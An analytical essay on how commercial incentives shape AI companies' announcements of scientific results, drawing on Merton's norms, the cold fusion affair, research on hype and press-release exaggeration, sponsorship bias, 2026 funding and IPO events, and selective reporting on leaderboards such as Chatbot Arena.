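# Commercial incentives and the ethics of AI companies' scientific announcements

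## How science expects results to be disclosed, and how AI companies are funded

The companies that build the largest AI systems also produce scientific and mathematical results, which they often announce in blog posts, calls with reporters and social media posts. These announcements inform researchers, and they also show customers and investors what the company's products can do. The three companies that make most of them have reason to care about that second audience. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have raised very large sums from outside investors, while Google DeepMind belongs to a publicly traded company. Whether money affects the timing and wording of the announcements is partly an ethical question, and critics usually judge it by the customs scientists follow when disclosing results to one another.

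Disclosure practice varies widely even within mathematics. On 11 November 2002 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a 39-page paper on a public server, and he added two more in 2003. Together they contained a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces that had stood for almost a century. Perelman held no press conference and never sent the papers to a journal. Other specialists spent about three years checking the argument and filling in details. On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind reported in a blog post that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. The company released the solutions with a short sketch of the method. The full paper on AlphaProof appeared in *Nature* more than fifteen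 months later, in November 2025. Both results were correct, but Perelman's readers could examine all of his work from the start, whereas DeepMind's readers could at first check only the solutions and had to trust the company about most of how its systems had found them.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The user enters the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, and that no extra assumption has been added. After that, a Lean proof establishes correctness about as firmly as anything can. It doesn't establish who had the idea first, whose earlier work the proof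 rests on, how many other problems the same system failed to solve, or whether the theorem matters much, so a company with a correct result can still handle all of these badly.

### Merton's norms and the reward for being first

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of scientists' customs in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*, which described four norms. Under the norm he called "communism", findings are common property, so discoverers give up control of a result by publishing it and keep only the recognition. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whether it comes from a famous laboratory or an unknown one. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until colleagues have examined the evidence.

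Merton attributed the remaining norm, disinterestedness, to scrutiny by colleagues rather than to any unusual unselfishness among scientists. Because colleagues could test what scientists reported, it was risky to let self-interest distort a report. So a company does not break the norm merely by wanting money, any more than a professor breaks it by wanting a promotion. On Merton's account, what matters is whether outsiders can check the report well enough to deter distortion. This is hard when the report is a capability claim, a statement that an AI system can do or has done a certain task, and only the company can run the system.

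Merton returned to the subject in 1957, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, to ask why people who profess modesty fight so bitterly over who came first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. His answer was that the norm of shared knowledge requires scientists to give their findings away, so the only property they retain is priority, the recognition for having found a result first. Recognition is the reward in science, and the first finder gets nearly all of it. This encourages people to publish promptly, which is good for everyone, but also to publish before they are ready. Merton saw plagiarism and faked data as extreme responses to the same pressure.

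Claiming a discovery and sharing it are separate acts, and scientists have long known how to do the one without the other. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a scrambled string of letters. Unscrambled, it reported that Saturn appeared to be three bodies. Galileo could go on observing in private and later prove that he had been first. A press announcement with the paper to follow works in much the same way, except that the public hears the claim at once. It also puts pressure on attribution, the crediting of the people and earlier works on which a result depends, since a blog post need not carry a list of references. (Mathematicians are now arguing over whether a machine can receive such credit at all: the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed, reserves it for humans.)

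### What the customs of publication protect

In peer review, independent experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who assess whether the methods suit the question, the conclusions follow and the paper cites the relevant earlier work. This protects readers who cannot judge these things for themselves. Reviewers seldom repeat experiments and mostly take the data as given, so peer review catches weak reasoning better than it catches fraud.

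A preprint is a full paper that its authors make public before peer review. The server stamps it with a date, which protects priority, and every specialist in the field can start checking it the same day. It does not protect lay readers from error. Perelman's papers were only ever preprints. Completeness matters, because a preprint that withholds the method, or a short technical note attached to a blog post, secures the date but gives colleagues little to examine.

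A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias how someone reports a result. Journals commonly ask authors to declare shareholdings, patents, consulting fees and employment. These declarations don't remove bias, but they help readers see where to look for it. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network of medical researchers, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions more often than studies without them. Readers of a company's blog post know that it comes from the company, but they may not know whether the people quoted in it own shares, whether the outside experts were paid, or whether the company is raising money.

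The Ingelfinger rule restricts when researchers can publicize their results. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that the journal would refuse papers whose results had already appeared elsewhere, including in news reports. He mainly wanted to keep the journal's contents new. His successor, Arnold Relman, argued that the rule served the public because doctors and patients should hear about a treatment after experts had reviewed the evidence, and doctors should be able to read the paper on the day their patients saw the news. Lawrence Altman, a physician and reporter for *The New York Times*, objected in *The Lancet* in 1996 that the rule delayed useful information and served the journals' commercial interests. Editors have since loosened it. They make exceptions for conference talks and urgent threats to public health, and many accept work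 that has already appeared as a preprint but still ask authors not to seek press coverage before publication.

The rule only ever restrained people who needed the journal. A young academic whose next job depends on a paper in *Nature* has a strong reason to keep quiet until it appears. A company that can reach millions of readers through its own website has much less to lose by announcing early. *Nature* still published the AlphaProof paper after Google DeepMind had publicised the result.

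Academics fall short of these standards too. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed 42 scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks, reported in 1974 that they often admired the opposite of Merton's norms, such as stubborn commitment to one's own theory and a degree of secrecy. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed almost 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. They found that the number of authors per paper rose, and that output per author fell when they divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. They suspect that "gift" authorship, the listing of people who contributed little, explains part of the decline, though they allow that large collaborations may take more effort. It would therefore be unfair to judge AI companies against an academia that always met its own standards. Still, an academic who pads an author list breaks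 a rule that colleagues recognise and a journal can enforce, whereas nobody enforces a comparable rule on a corporate blog.

### Cold fusion

The standard cautionary example of announcing science by press conference comes from a university. In 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, believed they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, in a glass cell on a laboratory bench. They had run a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was pursuing a related idea. He knew about their work because the US Department of Energy had asked him to review their grant proposal, so peer review had helped set up a contest over who would get credit for being first.

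The two groups met and planned to send papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. On 23 March the University of Utah, where Pons worked, held a press conference because it wanted to establish priority and protect its patents. The Utah legislature soon voted $5 million for the research, and the university's president asked Congress for $25 million more. Meanwhile, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment from news reports and faxed drafts. The short paper that appeared in April added little detail, and its first version left out a third author, the student Marvin Hawkins. Most careful attempts to reproduce the effect failed. In November a Department of Energy panel found the evidence unpersuasive and advised against setting up a special programme.

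People remember cold fusion because the claim was wrong, but the way it was announced would have been a fault even if the claim had been right. Other laboratories would still have lacked the details, and Jones would still have had a grievance. The pressures on the university were ordinary. Universities are supposed to patent useful inventions and look for funding, and scientists want to be first.

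### Hype, and what it is not

Critics often call company announcements hype, a word that covers several complaints. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Intemann (2022) defines hype as communication that exaggerates the benefits of a theory, treatment or technology, or the evidence for those benefits, in a way that either obscures risks or invites inferences the evidence does not support.

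This separates hype from error, since someone can exaggerate a sound result or describe a mistaken one modestly. It also separates hype from fraud. Some writers have applied the word "hype" to Theranos, which purported to run many medical tests on a single drop of blood. Intemann thinks that case was fraud, because the company made up its claims about what its technology could already do. Hype requires no false sentence and no intention to deceive. Her example of hype is a 2016 newspaper story about stem cell therapy for stroke, with a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again. The trial recorded serious adverse events in six of its eighteen patients, and its design could test only safety. The article mentioned the trial's size and design, but its emphasis would lead an ordinary reader to think there was good evidence that the treatment worked.

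Writers can also exaggerate by leaving things out. News stories about platelet injections for sports injuries named famous athletes who had used them. Most of the stories did not claim scientific proof, but they also did not mention that clinical trials had found little sign of a benefit. Intemann counts this as implicit hype. Selective reporting, or publishing successes without saying how many attempts failed, is also implicit hype. If a company lists the problems its model solved but leaves out how many it tried, everything it wrote may be true, and readers will still overestimate how often the model succeeds.

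The hardest distinction to draw is between hype and legitimate enthusiasm. Intemann treats enthusiasm as one of the proper aims of science communication, along with accuracy, clarity, trust and giving people what they need to make predictions. New fields need recruits and money, and nobody can explain why a result matters without going somewhat beyond the data. Exaggeration becomes hype when it defeats the aims that matter most to a given audience. Some salesmanship in a grant proposal may do no harm, because expert readers can discount it more easily than the public can. How strong the evidence must be also depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. When political leaders praised hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 treatment on the basis of a few small studies, patients with lupus ran short of a drug they needed and some people overdosed.

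A company's blog post reaches specialists, customers, reporters and investors at once, so a sentence that is fair enthusiasm to one reader can be hype to another. An expert who reads "solved an open problem" asks which problem and how many people had worked on it, while an investor may read the phrase as a forecast.

Intemann's account implies that counting words is not enough to detect hype. Cunningham and colleagues measured how often 139 promotional terms, including "novel", "unique" and "promising", appeared in abstracts relative to length. The frequency rose in all 23 fields they studied, and rose faster after 2023, as researchers took up AI writing tools. This is decent evidence that academic prose has become more promotional, but it cannot establish how much of it is hype, because some of those papers really were novel. Accusing an AI company of hype likewise requires comparing the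 wording of each announcement with the evidence, and two people who agree on all the facts may still differ over how much evidence was enough.

Intemann uses a separate word, alarmism, for inappropriate exaggeration of risks. She assumes that talk of risk produces caution. With AI, alarmism and hype can overlap, because anyone who warns that a model is dangerously capable is also saying that it is very capable.

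In announcements, companies convey how much a result matters largely through framing, meaning their choice of words, comparisons and omissions. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words such as "reasoning" that have a narrow technical sense and a much richer everyday one. A widely cited paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps left open whether the models were actually reasoning, but its title said that the technique "Elicits Reasoning". The speaker benefits from the richer sense and can retreat to the narrow one if anybody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", and they do not think it requires an intention to mislead. They trace the habit to the name of the field, which John McCarthy coined in 1955 for a research programme that needed attention and funds. They also hold the much more contestable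 view that artificial intelligence in the advertised sense does not exist, but their point about wording does not depend on it. Even if a system is extraordinarily good at mathematics, its makers can still choose words that suggest more than they have demonstrated.

### Where the money comes from

A young AI company spends far more on chips, data centres and staff than it earns from early sales, and it covers the difference mainly by selling shares. In a private funding round, the company issues new shares to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, the investors in that round got a little under 7 per cent of the company. A higher valuation lets existing owners give up less of the company for the same cash.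 No public market sets the share price each day, so it depends heavily on what investors believe about the company's future, and an impressive scientific result can change those beliefs.

OpenAI completed its largest funding round to date at the end of March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists the main investors as Amazon, with $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, with $30 billion each. Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either selling shares to the public or reaching a technological milestone. This ties funding to technical progress unusually directly, although the condition is that OpenAI reach the milestone, not that it publicise it.

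Amazon and Nvidia, which together promised about two thirds of that round, are also OpenAI's suppliers. Converge Digest listed the company's cloud suppliers at the time as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud, and its chip suppliers as Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, in addition to a chip OpenAI was developing with Broadcom. In such arrangements, a supplier invests in an AI company that spends much of its money on the supplier's products, so the supplier gains both from the sales and from any rise in the value of its stake. These investors know the technology well and are harder to fool than the general public, but they also have their own reasons to want the public to be impressed.

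*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres. It also cites net annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of September, up 77 per cent in a year. The commitments are about thirteen times that revenue. OpenAI will not have to pay them all at once, but it cannot meet them from present sales and must keep persuading people to lend or invest.

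That became harder in the autumn. On 7 November, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* that OpenAI had closed the first part of a new round. Two investors told the agency that the company had originally wanted up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. On 2 December, Kitson (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that the company was still struggling to close the smaller round because of limited interest from investors. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, as reports on private rounds usually do, but they agree that OpenAI had scaled back its plans.

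OpenAI began seeking this money in September and was still seeking it in December, so almost anything it announced that autumn coincided with its fundraising. The overlap shows that the company had a motive, but it is weak evidence that the motive determined the date of any announcement.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of its shares to the public. In the United States, the company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, and may keep it confidential at first. Shortly before the sale, its executives present the business to large investors in meetings known as a roadshow, and the banks running the sale use the response to help set a price. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it was moving towards an IPO, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*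 (2026). OpenAI followed a week later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrows that to the first half of the year, without naming a source.

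Anthropic went public first. On 18 November it set its price at $83 a share, which was above the range it had given investors and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). Investors had earlier expected a valuation nearer $2 trillion, according to Reuters. Trading began the next day. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares (Anthropic, 2026). Suppliers also helped finance Anthropic, which sold a further $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

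Both companies are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders, but the companies still need to raise money. Staff at AI companies also often hold shares, so a researcher who helps write an announcement may profit if it raises the company's value.

Listing on a stock exchange changes a company's commercial incentives but does not remove them. A listed company publishes accounts every quarter, securities law governs what it tells investors, and the market prices its shares every trading day. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for over two decades and can fund Google DeepMind's research from advertising revenue, so DeepMind's scientists do not have to raise a funding round of their own. But a single sentence about science can still affect Alphabet's share price. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement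 for its chatbot Bard that included an answer wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out the mistake, and on 8 February Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Some of the fall probably reflected a broader worry that Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, was pulling ahead in search. Google also sells cloud computing to OpenAI and owns shares in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the success of both rivals.

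## Why early and bold announcements pay, and what studies of exaggeration show

Investors most want to know how good an AI company's next models will be, but nobody outside the company can observe that. They look instead at visible feats, though few of them can judge a proof in combinatorics. The economist Michael Spence described this pattern in 1973 using job applicants. An employer who cannot see ability looks at degrees, because abler people need less effort to earn one. Solving a famous problem helps an AI company in a similar way. A solution is hard to fake, and an investor can understand without any mathematics that clever people had failed at the problem for eighty years. The wording of the announcement is a much weaker signal, because any company can easily write "breakthrough". An investor who cannot tell a famous problem from an obscure one has to take the company's word for which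 kind it solved.

Customers draw similar inferences. A law firm has no use for a theorem about prime numbers, but its partners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that a model able to prove one can also read a contract. Scientific results also help with hiring. The researchers who can train the most capable models can choose among employers, and many want to work where discoveries happen. They are also the readers most likely to notice an inflated claim, so real results probably attract them more reliably than bold language does.

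The people who write the announcements can also gain from them. An employee with $5 million of shares gains $50,000 on paper if a result lifts the company's value by 1 per cent. At a private company, staff can usually sell only when the company arranges it, so the gain matters most shortly before such a sale or a share offering. This can influence an announcement without anyone intending it, because people are easily persuaded of things that benefit them. Scientists who have just solved a problem are prone to overrate their achievement even without a financial incentive.

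All of this is inferred from what people stand to gain. These incentives give a company reasons to describe its results boldly, and some reason to have results ready when it is raising money. At other times, the pressure to hurry comes mainly from the fear that a rival will publish first.

### A small model of when to announce

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between speed and care. Suppose a company has a result that looks right, and must either announce it today or spend a month checking it. Let V be the value of being first, and q the chance that a rival publishes during that month. A serious fault might be an error in the argument or a failure to credit an earlier proof. Let e be the chance of such a fault if the company announces today, and e′ the chance after checking. Let L be the company's loss if it has to issue a correction.

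If the company announces today, it can expect V − eL. If it waits, it keeps the value of being first only when no rival appears, so it can expect (1 − q)V − e′L. Subtracting one from the other, announcing now beats waiting when

qV > (e − e′)L.

If q = 0.2, V = 100, e = 0.15, e′ = 0.05 and L = 100, waiting creates an expected loss of qV = 0.2 × 100 = 20. Checking reduces the expected loss by only (e − e′)L = 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the company announces without waiting.

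The company's calculation leaves out the losses a faulty announcement causes other people. Researchers may spend months building on the mistake or lose credit for work the company overlooked, and customers may buy the wrong product. If those losses come to 150, a fault causes a total loss of 250, and checking saves 0.1 × 250 = 25, more than the 20 lost by waiting. Waiting is then better overall, but the company still announces early because it bears only 100 of the 250.

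Even that comparison overstates one benefit of haste, because it counts the whole of V as a gain to society. When a rival announces first, it receives much of the recognition that the company loses. However, the model also ignores the benefit to everyone else of having a correct result a month sooner, which could be large for a medical treatment and is usually small for a theorem.

An approaching share offering raises V, because investors are about to set a price. It also raises L, since investors can sue over misleading statements and a correction in the middle of a roadshow would be very expensive. So it isn't obvious that a company close to a sale of shares will be more reckless than usual.

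A Lean proof strengthens the case for announcing early, because it leaves fewer faults for further checking to remove. Suppose the 15 per cent chance of a fault consists of 10 points for a wrong proof and 5 for missing attribution, and a month of checking would cut these to 3 and 2. If the company has a Lean proof at the start, the chance that the theorem is wrong drops to perhaps 1 per cent, but the chance of missing attribution is still 5 per cent. With these figures e is 0.06 and e′ is 0.03, so a month of checking lowers the chance of a fault by only 3 points. The company then does better to announce immediately whenever q exceeds 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without Lean.

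Machine checking therefore makes early announcement more attractive, which is reasonable as far as correctness goes. But in this example, five in six of the remaining faults are failures of attribution. Finding them takes a literature search and some emails to specialists, and most of the people who lose out when a company skips this work are outside the company.

### What races do to the quality of research

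The best evidence on the real size of q and V comes from structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and scores each structure on objective measures of quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) presents a fuller model of the same trade-off, in which scientists also choose which projects to enter. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

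Data from the archive support this. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's scientific potential from facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many papers had discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to have teams racing to solve them than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

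To test whether important proteins are simply harder to solve well, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker in these groups, as one would expect if racing caused much of it. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who had been led to expect stiff competition reported faster work and fewer quality checks. Later teams recovered most of the quality lost in the important protein structures, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

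Scientists lose less from being beaten to publication than they expect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that beaten teams received 21 per cent fewer citations. Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who on average expected to receive 59 per cent fewer, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025). The biologists estimated their chance of being beaten at 27 per cent, but the actual figure was 3 per cent.

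If V in the model is the percentage of citations at stake, qV is about 16 using the biologists' beliefs and about 0.6 using the true figures. Since the saving from checking was set at 10, rushing would look better to the biologists even though waiting would actually be better. The 10 is arbitrary, but whatever its value, the biologists overestimated the loss from delay by a factor of about 25.

AI companies may have more reason to worry about coming second. Several of them can set similar models to work on the same famous problems, and rival teams figured in the Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026. A company that comes second may also lose more than a fifth of the attention, because newspapers are less likely to cover a second result than researchers are to cite one. Still, a company bases its decisions on what it believes about its rivals, and it can easily overestimate a competitor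 that works in secret.

### Does exaggeration win attention?

A company can announce early in modest language, so whether bold language brings more attention is a separate question. Researchers have tested it mainly on health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a release as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, presented a correlation as a cause, or applied an animal study to people. Among the releases where each fault was possible, 40 per cent inflated the advice, 33 per cent the causal claim and 36 per cent the relevance to humans.

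Sumner and colleagues found that when a press release overstated the evidence for a cause, 81 per cent of news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. For overstating what animal studies showed about humans, the figures were 86 and 10 per cent. Reporters could in principle have misread the papers in the same way as the press officers, so these figures don't prove that the releases misled them. But Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help to draft the releases and approve them.

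Exaggerated press releases did not get significantly more coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the work with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 and came to the same conclusion in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019). The table gives the share of releases that led to at least one news story.

| What the release might exaggerate | 2011, not exaggerated | 2011, exaggerated | 2014–15, not exaggerated | 2014–15, exaggerated |
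|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 52% | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| Cause and effect | 50% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| Relevance to humans | 43% | 50% | 35% | 44% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, but all favour exaggeration, and the samples were too small to rule out a useful gain. For causal claims in 2011, the data were compatible with anything from 9 points less coverage to 22 points more. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases, by Schat and colleagues, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. Together, the studies are consistent with a moderate benefit or none, but they don't support the belief that a plain release is bound to fail.

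Caveats don't seem to reduce news coverage much either. In the 2011 sample, 69 per cent of releases with a warning about causation got coverage, against 51 per cent of those without. But warnings were rare, and the releases that had them may have been the most newsworthy anyway. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up on journals' own press releases, gave broadly similar results on exaggeration.

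Publicity about exaggeration may reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found overstated causal claims in 28 per cent of press releases from before the 2014 paper and 13 per cent of those from after it. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, and something else may have changed between the two years.

These findings apply only partly to AI companies. A university competes with hundreds of others for newspaper coverage, whereas OpenAI will get coverage whatever it writes. But a large AI company can influence how big a claim the stories repeat, and the evidence on that point is stronger, because most reporters matched the strength of the claims in the press release even though they could have checked the peer-reviewed paper. A reporter who receives a blog post before the paper is out has less to check it against.

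Some adjectives deserve immediate suspicion. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, had three researchers judge promotional adjectives in 550 sentences from successful US grant applications. They classed "groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" as hype every time, but "novel" only 36 per cent of the time and "first" 34 per cent. The 100 per cent figure is partly an artefact, because the guidelines told the judges to treat those four words as hyperbole. Batalo and colleagues concede that penicillin really was revolutionary. An AI proof of something nobody had managed to prove for decades may deserve a strong adjective too.

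### What sponsorship does to results

Health research also offers the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for studies of its own products. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that it worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality.

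Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checklist and better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer a bias that the usual checks miss. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative. Part of the gap may also be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed.

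A smaller finding is more relevant to announcements. In six papers that checked whether studies' conclusions agreed with their results, agreement was less common in sponsored studies than in others, at a ratio of 0.83. So a sponsor's interest could still affect how people describe the data after they are collected.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Trials become highly cited partly because they succeed, so both figures are higher than they would be for trials in general.

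An AI company, like a drug company, tests and describes its own product. But outside researchers can buy a drug and run their own trial, which gave the reviewers independent studies to compare. When a result comes from an unreleased AI model, there are no independent studies to compare it with, so nobody can calculate a figure like 1.27 for AI. Mathematics has an advantage because, when a proof is machine-checked, bias can enter almost only through the choice of what to publish and the account of why it matters.

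### What share prices reveal

If announcements make money for companies, share prices should reflect it. Economists test this with event studies. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return around an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return. For example, if a share rises 3 per cent on a day when the market's movement predicts a rise of 1 per cent, its abnormal return is 2 per cent. One day's result is weak evidence, so economists average the results over many announcements.

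OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's have traded for only a few weeks, so researchers cannot yet learn much about either from this method. They have studied other companies' shares instead. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use from 380 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) that had passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models. They ranked listed firms' exposure to AI by how closely their shares had moved with growth in that use. In the five days around a release by a leading AI developer, shares in the most exposed firms outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. After the standard adjustments for other influences on returns, the gap was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant.

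So major releases probably do move share prices, but with the release weeks removed, exposed firms still gained about a third of a percentage point a week over the least exposed. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He, 2026) found that in Taiwan, shares that brokers and websites had labelled as AI stocks outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements. The label itself affected the size of the response, which suggests that some investors were trading on a theme. But the gains went to shareholders of other companies, and most of these events were launches of products that customers could buy, which are a different kind of news from a proof.

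The same news can raise some companies' share prices and lower others'. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined several events from early that year, starting with news from Anthropic in January. Around 24 February, share prices fell most at firms whose revenue was most at risk if AI sped up the modernisation of old systems. But trading volume rose almost as much in the comparison group as in the affected firms, and the paper presents its results as exploratory.

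Event studies also cannot settle whether companies time their announcements for financial reasons. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 model releases and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. His results for shares were too noisy to support a conclusion. Reading any of these movements as an effect of the releases requires assuming that release dates are unrelated to whatever else is moving the market, and that assumption fails if companies pick their dates with investors in mind.

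During the dot-com boom, bold wording could pay very well, even apart from the news itself. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau reported in 2001 that shares in companies that switched to internet-style names gained about 74 per cent more than expected in the ten days around the announcement. Companies that did little business online gained about as much as the rest.

Investors have responded less favourably to AI announcements. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 AI-related announcements by large European firms from 2015 to 2024 and found an average abnormal return of −0.176 per cent over three days. The reaction was less negative when a firm named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti)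 found no significant effect in 138 announcements by Britain's largest listed companies. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) found that early adopters that described concrete plans in their filings gained an advantage, while markets penalised vague talk about AI.

This is evidence against the idea that investors believe whatever companies tell them. But it concerns ordinary companies that say they will use AI, and shareholders can judge a supermarket's plans more easily than a laboratory's claim about a theorem. Still, it suggests that specific claims impress investors more than grand ones. If the same is true for AI developers, they have a financial reason to name the exact problem they solved, and less reason to call the result historic.

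Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, examined whether scientific publishing can give warning of a bubble, a period when excitement pushes prices far above what businesses are worth. They mapped who cited whom in internet research from 1994 to 2001 and in AI research from 2017 to 2024, combined these networks with data on share indices and new listings, and tested whether patterns from the first period could forecast the second. The dot-com patterns did not reliably predict an AI bubble. They conclude that AI is either in a new kind of bubble or in none, which leaves open whether there is a bubble at all. A method that learns from a single past bubble is unlikely to settle that, and citation networks contain no information about how companies word their announcements.

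### Selective reporting and the missing denominator

Selective reporting misleads more when more failures go unreported. Suppose company A's model solves 5 of 10 open problems, company B's solves 5 of 1,000, and both companies publish only their five correct proofs. A customer with one problem to solve would pay much more for A's model, but couldn't tell from the announcements which model was better. Even A's success rate may overstate its model's ability if the staff chose problems that looked easy or let the model try each one 500 times.

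Leaving out failed attempts at proofs distorts the success rate, but each successful proof is still valid. When a result can occur by luck, reporting only the successes can make it look as though something worked when nothing did. If an AI system proposes 20 useless drugs, and the laboratory test wrongly passes a useless drug 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A company that reports only that drug is reporting a real test result, but a reader who assumes it was the only drug tested will put the chance of a fluke at 5 per cent.

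*Phantom Evidence* (2026) treats this as a gap between what researchers report and what their audience takes it to mean. It argues for disclosing selection because hiding it misleads people if it affected the evidence, and mentioning it takes only a little journal space if it didn't. A company has more to lose from disclosure, since a success rate of one in 200 would hurt its marketing.

The clearest documented case among AI companies involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating much like a chess player's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months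 of 2025.

To test the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is consistent with chance, and a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that chance variation. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they also have an interest in the matter. They disclose this, and other groups could repeat the experiment with the identical copies.

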